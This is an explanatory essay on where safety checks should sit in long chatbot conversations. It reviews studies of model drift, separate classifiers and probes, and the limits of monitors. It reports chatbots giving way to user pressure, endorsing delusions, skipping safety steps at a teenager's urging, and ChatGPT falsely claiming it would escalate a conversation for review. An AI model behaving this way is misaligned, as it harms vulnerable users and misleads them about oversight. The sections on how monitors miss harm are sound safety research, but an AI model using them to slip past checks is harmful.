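# Separate safety checks or the model's own judgment in long conversations

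## Where a safety check can sit in a long conversation

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that continue the text they receive a small piece at a time. To guard against harmful replies, the companies train the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. They also run separate programs that inspect what users write and what the model writes back. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in the model's safety training. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges", and that parts of the training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

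The post followed a wrongful-death suit by Maria and Matt Raine, who allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam after months of conversations, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI did not quantify the decline or specify how long a conversation has to be before it starts. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected for their likelihood of failure. OpenAI ran the test itself and used its own standard of a good reply, but the result does suggest that training can restore some of the reliability lost in long conversations.

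In its August statement, OpenAI admitted to faults in both the model's own judgment and its separate safety check. A model may judge less well after exchanging hundreds of messages with someone, which is a reason to let a component that took no part in the conversation decide instead. But some content that OpenAI meant to block got through, usually because the classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe") underestimated how severe the content was. The statement therefore doesn't settle whether the model or a separate component should judge, or how much of the conversation the judge should see.

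### How a chat system handles a session

A session is one continuous conversation or agent run. An agent is a model that takes actions such as searching the web or running code. A session consists of turns, each containing a user's message and the model's reply.

The model keeps no running memory of the session. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including the new message, and writes one reply from that text. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". Developers who build on Claude also send the full history every time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Both companies also offer to store the history on their servers (Anthropic in a trial feature) so that developers don't have to resend it. The model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI bills for all of it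 again on every turn.

A model's context is the text it has available when it produces an output. The context window is the maximum length of that text, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many current Claude models have a window of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. The context normally begins with a system prompt, a text written by the company or developer. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic uses its own to give Claude current information and encourage certain behaviors.

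Suppose each turn in a session averages 400 tokens. On turn 58, the model receives 57 × 400 = 22,800 tokens of history plus a new message of perhaps 30 tokens. The new message is about 0.13% of the conversation text, and the whole conversation fills only about 2% of a million-token window. A session can therefore be long enough to worry OpenAI while the window is still nearly empty. Even with room left, the model may not use the context well. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect called "context rot".

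When a conversation approaches the limit, Claude's apps make room by replacing earlier messages with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. After compaction, even the model that has processed the conversation from the start is working partly from a summary.

### The components that can judge

The conversational model is the language model that writes the replies the user reads or takes the actions the user asked for. An in-context judgment is this model's own decision about whether to go along with a request, made with the session so far in its context. Drift is a change in the conversational model's behavior over a session that a fresh copy, given the same request, would not show.

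A checker is any other component that judges whether a message, reply or action is safe. The simplest kind is a text classifier, which assigns text a label or a score. A guard model is a language model trained to check text against a list of unsafe categories; Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a well-known example. A probe is a small classifier that reads the conversational model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text, instead of the text itself.

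### Four questions

Choosing between a stateless and an in-context safety check involves four decisions: who judges, what the judge sees, what it remembers, and what it can do with its verdict. A designer can make each decision separately, and companies have combined them in some odd ways.

Anthropic's self-assessment relies on the conversational model's own judgment, but as a separate step after the reply. Right after Claude replies, the system appends a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. The same model, with the whole conversation still in its context, then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how high a priority the case should have for human review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that, on the model Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78%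 of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a check flags, was 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, harmful conversations that both miss don't count against the 78%.

A separate safety checker can be given a single message or a whole conversation. Llama Guard 3 as released scores individual messages. *TRACE* (2026), a study of adversarial conversations with many turns, gives the same released model the full conversation after every reply and instructs it to consider where the user's requests are heading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses an exchange classifier, which reads the model's reply together with the input that led to it. The classifier evaluates each segment of the reply within the full conversation, because some replies look harmless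 out of context.

Probes are also separate components, but they have no independent view of the session because their input is the conversational model's own state, which depends on everything in its context. If fifty turns of pressure change how the model represents a request, they also change what the probe receives, and it's hard to know in advance whether that helps or hurts. OpenAI uses such activation classifiers to monitor its models' internal activity involving tools, as distinct from ChatGPT conversations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, these classifiers inspect activity at every token and pass potential concerns to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute runs on everything and a check that uses more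 runs only on what the first one flags.

Whether a safety check keeps information between turns is separate from how much of the conversation it reads. A stateful check keeps a record, such as a risk score, from one turn to the next, while a stateless check carries nothing over. A stateless check can still reread the whole transcript on every turn, and a stateful one can read a single message at a time and carry forward only a number. The conversational model itself is stateless, in the sense used in OpenAI's developer guide. It has the history only because the software supplies it again each time, and the software could supply the same text to a checker.

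The component that writes the record can also be separate from the one that decides. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them to judge later conversations when a serious concern makes them relevant.

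After a safety check gives its verdict, a product can block the reply or replace it with a generic refusal, as *TRACE* does with what its guard model flags. It can also hand the next reply to a different model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message. Self-assessment does none of this, but its score helps people decide what to review.

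A conversational model can write that it has alerted someone when it has no means of doing so. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, spent nearly a month in a delusional episode that the chatbot encouraged, and then asked it to report the episode to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. Adler (2025) went through more than a million words of the transcripts and, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, counts this among the chatbot's false promises.

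### Three test cases

The following invented cases put different demands on whoever is judging.

1. On turn 4 a user voices rage at a former partner. The conversation moves on to other things. On turn 58 the same user asks a plain question about public records, such as which office keeps the register of property owners.
2. A novelist has been drafting a thriller with the model's help. Turn 58 contains a line of dialogue that, lifted out of the book, reads as a threat.
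3. A user presses the model for fifty turns to agree that he can stop taking his medication. Then he asks it to confirm that he can.

In the first case, a checker that reads only turn 58 has nothing to flag. OpenAI describes this pattern, in which a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something quite different alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. That doesn't mean the model should refuse. Someone furious with an ex may need to know who owns the house for a court case, and the anger may have passed after 53 turns on other subjects. But a checker or model can take turn 4 into account only if it receives that turn in some form.

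The novelist has the opposite problem. Without the earlier turns, which show that the line of dialogue is harmless, the check raises a false alarm. Trimming the history can thus raise both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, the share of harmful items that a check lets through.

In the medication case, the history itself is the problem, because fifty turns of pushing might weaken the model's judgment. A separate judge that hasn't seen those turns could have an advantage, but it would need to see more than the final message, which may only ask for a yes. That message together with a reply telling him to go ahead and stop taking the medication might be enough to raise concern without the earlier turns.

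*TAF-MED* (2026) covers conversations in which users declare in their first message that they mean to treat themselves. A separate model, GPT-4o, graded 12,000 replies as safe, leaky or unsafe, reading each dialogue from the start through the reply being graded. The results on a model's judgment in long conversations therefore depend partly on how well GPT-4o handled those conversations itself.

### The argument for separate checks

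As an answer to OpenAI's problem with long conversations, the case for a separate check rests on five premises:

1. The conversational model's safety judgment worsens as a session gets longer.
2. A separate check stays accurate: it judges turn 58 as well as it would judge turn 1.
3. The check can do without whatever context its designers withhold from it.
4. Its cost, in delay and in computing, is bearable.
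5. Its verdict takes effect: it changes what the user receives.

OpenAI's statement supports the first premise, and so does *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), in which the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh level of depth. A separate check could be worth having even if this premise were false, because companies usually add checks to the model's own judgment rather than replace it. Suppose the model lets through 10% of harmful requests and the checker also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the checker misses exactly the cases that the model misses, 10% still get through and the checker adds only false alarms.

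Conversation length matters when it changes one of these miss rates. If the model's miss rate rises from 10% to 50% over a session while an independent checker's stays at 10%, 5% of harmful requests get past both. If the checker's miss rate also rises to 50%, contrary to the second premise, 25% get past both.

The second and third premises are hard to satisfy together. A check that reads only the latest message is barely exposed to the length of the session, so it meets the second premise almost automatically. But it works only if the third premise also holds, and in the case of the angry ex-partner it doesn't. A check that reads the full transcript doesn't need the third premise, because nothing is withheld from it, but it has to process the same long text as the conversational model and might fail in the same way. Most designs in use fall between these two. They use a trimmed view, a running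 score or a summary, and each relies on a guess about which parts of the history matter.

Reading the whole conversation at every turn also makes the fourth premise harder to defend. At 400 tokens a turn, a checker that reads only the current turn processes 58 × 400 = 23,200 tokens over 58 turns. One that rereads the whole session each time processes 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 58) = 684,400, about thirty times as many. The ratio grows with the length of the session, although reusing earlier computation, as self-assessment does, can reduce the amount of new computation needed.

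The fifth premise is easy to forget because studies of checkers mostly measure whether the verdict is right. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages in the Brooks transcripts, but Brooks had still received those messages.

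## How a model's own safety judgment changes as a conversation grows

The case for separate checks rests on the claim that the conversational model's safety judgment worsens as a session gets longer. A controlled test would give the same model a late message without the earlier conversation and compare its reply with the original. Any consistent difference would be drift. But many late messages, such as "So I can stop, then?", can't be answered sensibly without the earlier conversation. Most researchers therefore compare early replies with late ones, although early and late turns differ in several ways at once.

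A model's safety judgment may change during a long conversation for at least four reasons. Instructions from the start may lose influence as more text follows them. The model may shift toward what the user seems to want or believe. It may slip from the assistant character it learned in training into another one. The user may also keep pressing for the same thing, which can trigger any of the other three. The cause matters because repeating a rule might help if the rule has lost influence, but would do little if the model still registers the rule but goes along with the user anyway.

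### Sustained pressure

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* reports the steepest measured decline. Two copies of the same model talked to each other, so neither side was more capable. One played the assistant, and the other played a user who pursued a fixed harmful goal throughout. A separate guard model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The study measures depth in messages, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

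Share of replies that Llama Guard 4 labelled safe:

| Model | Harmful request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

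The figures for the sixth reply come from complete trees of conversations. At each turn, the side speaking produced two alternative messages, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations by depth 11. The experiment used ten such trees per model and request. There were too many branches to follow them all to depth 101, so the longer runs sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request.

Most of the decline happens early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B dropped 44 percentage points between its first and sixth replies and another 18 over the next 45 replies.

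The worsening replies can't be attributed to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated requests and the model's own earlier concessions all grow together, and the study doesn't separate them. The simulated user's messages generally became more innocuous as the conversations went on, and after fifteen or twenty turns about half or more counted as safe. A model that reacted only to the latest message should have recovered, but the replies kept getting worse, so something in the history probably matters. This inference isn't certain, because an innocuous follow-up can still advance a harmful request, and a hostile conversation may also have influenced Llama Guard's labels.

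*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots under a more ordinary kind of pressure. GPT-5.2 generated 50 fictional patient profiles from a template, then played those patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. GPT-5.2 also judged every reply, and a conversation ended when the chatbot first overstepped a boundary, for example by taking on the role of a doctor or presenting itself as the patient's only support. The most common breach was a promise that everything would definitely be fine. The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the patients followed a fixed path of escalation, and at turn 4.64 when they adapted each message to weaknesses in the previous reply. About the same share of conversations ended in a breach under both approaches.

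The average of 9.21 turns to the first overstep could arise without any decline in the model's judgment. A model with a constant one-in-nine chance of overstepping at each turn would first overstep at turn nine on average, if the conversation went on long enough. The fixed path also makes later turns harder. The gap between the two averages is more useful. A user who exploits each small concession gets the model to overstep in half as many turns, so the number of turns is a poor guide to how much pressure a model has been under.

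### Early instructions losing influence

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests a model without a hostile user. The model acts as an agent investigating a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it reads a file with eight formatting rules: three things every reply must include, such as an incident number, and five it must avoid, such as bullet points. The user then asks it, in neutral words, to carry on investigating, and at some point between turn 5 and turn 25 asks for a full written report. The request is the same whenever it comes, so this is close to a clean test of how the amount of history affects the model's response.

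In the plain version of the experiment, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage favors the explanation that the rules receive a shrinking share of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier text. The model can also copy a required phrase from its own recent replies, but has nothing to copy when the rule is to leave something out.

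The decline clearly affects only some models and some rules, so the results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on the word "however" in every trial at both turn 5 and turn 25, but its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Qwen 3.5 was required to end its report with an audit tag but did so in only 47% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule at any conversation length tested. GPT-4.1 broke at least one rule in 10% of trials at turn 5 and 3% at turn 25. Each percentage is based on about 30 trials, so small differences mean little.

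Conversation length may also be better measured in text than in turns. Across the whole experiment, the amount of text in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction. When Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of software tool descriptions, several models broke more rules as early as turn 5. Padding of similar length with no cloud or security content had much less effect on the two models that received it, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the failures.

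This experiment separates forgetting from user pressure and sycophancy, since the user never asks for a bullet point. It can't fully separate forgetting from self-imitation, because a lapse at turn 10 is still in the context at turn 16. The result is only indirectly relevant to safety, because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests but not to avoid bullet points, and that training isn't part of the context, where later text can weaken an instruction's effect. The result applies more naturally to a developer's own rules, such as an instruction never to discuss doses. Gamage didn't test whether models stop following such rules at the same rate.

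An older experiment found a similar effect with persona instructions. In this 2024 study by Li and colleagues, cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. Li and colleagues traced the drift to the model paying less and less attention to the system prompt that described the persona.

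### Accommodation to the user

A model can give way to a user even when its instructions are still in its context, and the user doesn't have to be hostile. In the medical conversations in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), the model became less likely to keep its first answer when users repeatedly raised alternative explanations. It also became worse at recognizing the correct explanation when the user proposed it. It had lost some of its ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which is a more serious fault than stubbornness or agreeableness alone.

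*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) best isolates the effect of the user's behavior. The researchers tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot refused something or set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued the copies separately. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager pushed back with emotional pressure. The copies were identical up to that point, so neither length nor earlier content can explain a difference between them.

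Pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for giving a mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 for advice on medication. A system prompt that identified the user as a teenager and asked for extra care reduced these increases to 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points. Some of the effect may arise because a teenager who pushes back gives the chatbot another chance to fail, while one who accepts a limit may not ask again. The comparison therefore shows that persistence makes failure more likely, but not that the chatbot would refuse the same message at the start of a new conversation.

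Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots write out before they reply. In 6% of cases, the chatbot recognized a risk in its reasoning and then chose to skip or postpone a step that the clinicians' criteria required. An automated judge failed 68% of those replies. The chatbot almost always skipped the step because the teenager had refused it. The teenager didn't want to tell anyone, so the chatbot wouldn't suggest doing so. A better detector inside the same model wouldn't fix these cases, because the model had already noticed the danger and let the teenager talk it out of acting.

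The model also goes along with its own earlier replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people, most of them members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time.

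A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, with a half-life of just under half a reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker initial effect on its later ones, but the half-life was about two and a half replies. By the published estimates, the effect remaining after two replies is 5.68 × e^(−1.51 × 2) ≈ 0.28 for a user's message and 1.25 × e^(−0.27 × 2) ≈ 0.73 for one of the chatbot's own. These effects add up when delusional messages follow one another closely. On average, the accumulated effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages raised the log-odds of another delusional reply by 1.09, roughly tripling the odds.

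These conversations are real, which is rare in this literature, but the data are observational. One delusional reply would also predict the next if the topic kept both sides talking about a conscious machine. The sample consists of people for whom things went badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary long conversation takes this course.

### A shift in the persona

Before companies train a language model to act as an assistant, it learns to continue text by all kinds of characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a model strays from the assistant character. They had three open-weight models play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the activations of the ordinary assistant to get a direction inside the network, the "Assistant Axis".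 A model's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like its current state is.

Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed within their usual range in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature. In individual cases, this shift came with serious failures. One model promised an increasingly isolated user to be with them forever, and another endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

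Perhaps little of this shift is drift, meaning a change that a fresh copy of the model wouldn't show. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A fresh copy that received the same emotional disclosure might land in nearly the same place. The shift can also reverse. A model that had taken on the role of a criminal broker returned to its usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The conversation's history still matters, but part of its influence comes through what the user writes next.

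Personas are linked to harmful answers even in short conversations. In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, the first turn assigned the model a role and the second asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

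*ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding sessions, mostly in the model's tone and how it describes itself. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that coding is stable, both because of the kind of drift and because the sessions ran for as many as 1,500 steps, far beyond 15 turns. Across 23 models from 10 organizations, some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted which pattern a model followed. A model that no longer sounds like an assistant hasn't necessarily become less safe, so these results are stronger evidence that models change than that their safety judgment worsens.

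In conversations about mental health, harm may come from repetition. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users and found that risk typically built up over several turns, as individually supportive replies kept reinforcing whatever made the user vulnerable. For example, reassuring an anxious person thirty times may feed the anxiety, even though reassuring them once is kind. This can happen even if the model's judgment is as good at turn 20 as at turn 2.

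In the real chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations in which the chatbot professed affection or misrepresented its sentience or abilities were about twice as long as those in which it didn't. Long conversations may bring on such claims, or the claims may keep people talking. A researcher who finds worse replies in longer real conversations has to allow for both possibilities.

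### Whether drift levels off, and what reminders do

If drift kept growing without limit, any model would eventually become unusable as its own judge. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles instead. At each turn they compared the probabilities that a test model assigned to possible continuations with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

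D_t = Σ q_t(y) · log( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

Here q_t(y) is the probability the test model gives to continuation y at turn t, and p_t(y) is the reference model's. The sum is zero when the two models give every continuation the same probability.

They then modeled the change in divergence from one turn to the next as change = a + b × D_t, where D_t is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, with a balance point at D* = −a/b. For example, if a is 4 and b is −0.2, the balance point is 20, and a divergence of 25 would be expected to change by 4 − 0.2 × 25 = −1 on the next turn. The estimated balance point for LLaMA-3.1-8B was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Scores from an AI judge also rose by 0.2 to 0.6 on a five-point scale across the models they tested, though in some runs the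 divergence started climbing again after the reminder.

The tested models played the customer in customer service conversations, so "drift" here means that a simulated shopper loses track of what it wanted to buy. The conversations lasted only around ten turns. Noisy measurements can also produce a negative b even while the underlying level is slowly climbing, because the reading after an unusually high one tends to be lower.

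For safety, the choice of reference matters most. Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the reference and gave it the same conversation history as the test model. If fifty turns of pleading moved both models in the same direction, the divergence between them would stay flat. The study therefore measured whether a weaker model keeps up with a stronger one over a conversation, not whether either would answer as a fresh copy does.

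A decline that levels off can still leave most replies unsafe. In the long adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies also falls steeply at first and then slowly, ending as low as 15%.

Results on reminders are more encouraging. In *ContextEcho*, a single reminder of the assistant's role largely restored its usual tone in all 23 models, while compaction didn't reliably do so. Gamage proposes restating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, but doesn't test this in any of the three versions of the experiment.

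Lu and colleagues found a way to intervene without adding any text. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The network's internal state is h, the axis is v, and τ is the minimum allowed value along that axis. When the state is already assistant-like enough, the last term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula moves the state up to the minimum. Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of general ability. It also corrected the bad replies when Lu and colleagues replayed the distressing conversations. Capping requires access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own models but its customers usually don't.

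Companies can also remind users to take breaks. OpenAI added gentle reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, but it published no figures on whether they help or how people respond to them.

The drawback of a scheduled reminder is that it appears when a session is long, regardless of what the session contains. An instruction to watch for signs of crisis would also reach the novelist on turn 58, and it might make the model question the novelist's state of mind over a line of fiction. A user who can't see the reminder wouldn't know why the tone had changed. Reminding the model of a goal, as Dongre and colleagues did, carries less of this risk than reminding it to look for trouble. These experiments don't count false alarms in long, harmless sessions, so they can't show how much harm a safety reminder does.

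### Training against drift

The strongest reply to the first premise is that drift is a fault of particular models, and companies can train it away. OpenAI supports its estimate of more than 95% reliability in long conversations by comparing two versions of GPT-5. In long conversations with requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, the October 3, 2025 version was safer than its predecessor, and its safety declined less as the conversations went on. If that is right, training can slow the decline as well as make a model safer at the start.

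Training can change safety scores quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October version with the one from August 15, seven weeks earlier. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance, and from 81% to 89% on requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the older version's low scores. The addendum doesn't break the scores down by conversation length, so it is much weaker evidence about drift than the comparison on long conversations.

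In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates. If these are relative increases, the share of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases could have risen from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The earlier share can't have been above two-thirds, since a 50% increase from there reaches 100%. For harm to others, the earlier share could have been as high as 86%, so the smaller gain may partly reflect a higher starting rate.

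The May tests must also differ from the October one, since 95% reliability can't improve by half. OpenAI designed the May tests to be challenging, so even the missing starting rates wouldn't describe ordinary use. Without matching figures for short conversations, the gains don't show whether the gap between short and long ones has narrowed.

The evidence on forgetting comes from agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This is the only fix here that targets a single cause of drift, and it fits with what Gamage found. However, OpenAI gave no figures for it. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole run before restoring access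 to the model, so it evidently didn't consider the model's improved judgment enough by itself.

Accommodation has proved harder to remove. Mock and colleagues' November 2026 study included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and pushback on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse still raised failures in more than 80% of the chatbots. Overall failure rates ranged from 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without the teenage-user prompt. The chatbots faced the same scenarios, so a good part of that spread must come from how the companies built and trained them. The first premise is therefore true of many models and much less true of some, and a company would have to measure its own model to know how far the premise applies.

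### What the model gains from the history

Conversation history can cause the problems described so far, but it also gives the model evidence for judging risk. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well language models judged suicide risk in Chinese group chats as they saw more of the conversation. Recognition of depressive remarks and suicidal thoughts improved steeply with context. The models recognized suicide attempts poorly at first and did much better only once they had seen most of the chat. The conversational model already has all of this material, so no one has to decide in advance which parts will matter.

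Whether a model should answer some questions depends on the earlier conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of three-turn dialogues about the same scene. In one example, a user looking at a picture of people near a cliff edge asks which sections of rock might give way. The final question can be the same in both dialogues, but the model should answer only if the user began by asking about safety precautions, and not if they began by asking where best to push someone.

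Liu and colleagues also found that models can have the context and still use it poorly. The 15 models they tested tended either to miss risks that built up gradually or to refuse harmless requests. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' detection declined relative to clinicians', which suggests that a skilled reader can get more from the transcript than the models do. If so, the problem is how the models weigh the history, and developers have a reason to improve the model before taking the history away.

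The other advantage of in-context judgment is that the conversational model can act on it by writing a different answer, whereas a product can do only a few things with a classifier's label. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest, an approach it calls safe completion. The model can also reply with a question about the user's intent, which is often the easiest way to settle an ambiguous case.

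By turn 58 of the second test case, the model has helped the novelist draft much of the thriller. The conversation shows who makes the threat, who receives it and why the scene needs it, so the model can judge the line as dialogue. The history can also give the model reason for caution. If the victim has the same full name as a landlord the novelist complained about on turn 12, the model can write the scene with another name and ask about the coincidence. A judge that saw only the line of dialogue would have no basis for either response.

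The novelist's requests do carry some risk. Lu and colleagues found that asking a model to write in a particular voice pushes it away from its usual persona, and a villain's voice presumably does so more than most. But their writing conversations as a whole stayed within the range of the assistant persona. On this evidence, the model's judgment should hold up well in the novelist's session, and withholding the conversation history would do the most damage there.

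The user who wants to stop taking his medication is in the opposite position. These studies found models moving toward almost exactly the reply he wants. Pushback made models fail more often on medication advice, the most common breach with simulated patients was promising that nothing would go wrong, and repeated suggestions of alternatives made a model less likely to keep its first medical opinion. Any small concessions the model has already made over the fifty turns are also in its context. A fresh judge would have a real advantage in deciding whether it is safe to tell him "yes, you can stop."

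It would be less useful for deciding what to tell him instead. The model with the history knows which drug he takes, which side effects he described and what he is afraid of. It can decline to confirm that he can stop taking the drug, explain that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, and help him list the side effects for whoever prescribed it. A generic refusal gives him none of this, and he may stop taking the drug anyway.

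## What a check of single messages misses, and what a running record adds

Fifty turns of pleading have no cumulative effect on a checker that reads one message at a time. But the checker will miss conversations that look harmful only when you read several turns together, no matter how well it judges each message.

### Harm that no single turn shows

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. They compare two kinds of score. One, g, rates a turn by itself and raises an alarm at a threshold τ. The other, G, can also use the earlier turns and has its own threshold θ. A session S has accumulated risk when all of these hold:

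1. The session as a whole breaks the safety policy: y(S) = 1.
2. Every turn looks acceptable by itself: max g(tᵢ) < τ.
3. A score that uses the history raises an alarm: max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

A user might ask, over several turns, where a private individual works, which days they go in and which neighborhood they live in. Each answer might score 0.2 or 0.3, below a threshold of 0.7, but together the answers could help someone follow that person home.

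The second condition makes the definition depend on a particular checker. Lowering τ to 0.25 would catch some of these turns, but it would also flag many people looking up a colleague. The third condition excludes harm that even the full history doesn't reveal, as when a user never gives any sign of what the answers are for.

The ex-partner case from the first section fits the second condition well. The question about public records on turn 58 is ordinary, and the rage on turn 4 probably stays under the threshold too, since people often vent to chatbots. Whether the session is harmful depends on what the user means to do with the answer, and two users could write the same 58 messages with different intentions.

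### The most a checker can get from what it reads

There is a hard limit on how well any checker can separate harmful from harmless sessions, and it depends only on what the checker receives. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a standard result from statistics to safety monitors. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful sessions flagged and the share of harmless sessions passed. Flagging everything, flagging nothing and tossing a coin all score 50%. For any checker,

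balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

TV is the total-variation distance between what the checker reads in harmful sessions and what it reads in harmless ones. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible inputs, in how often the two kinds of session produce an input from the set. TV is 0 if both kinds produce each input equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same input.

The proof takes two lines. Let A be the set of inputs that the checker passes, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the probabilities that a harmless and a harmful session produce an input from A. Then

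balanced accuracy = 1/2 × [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = 1/2 + 1/2 × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

and the last bracket can't be larger than TV, because TV is the biggest such difference. A checker reaches the limit by flagging every input that is more common in harmful sessions than in harmless ones.

In the ex-partner case, a group of harmful and harmless sessions might all end with the same question about public records. A checker that reads only this question receives the same words every time, so TV is 0 and the ceiling is 50%, however capable the checker is.

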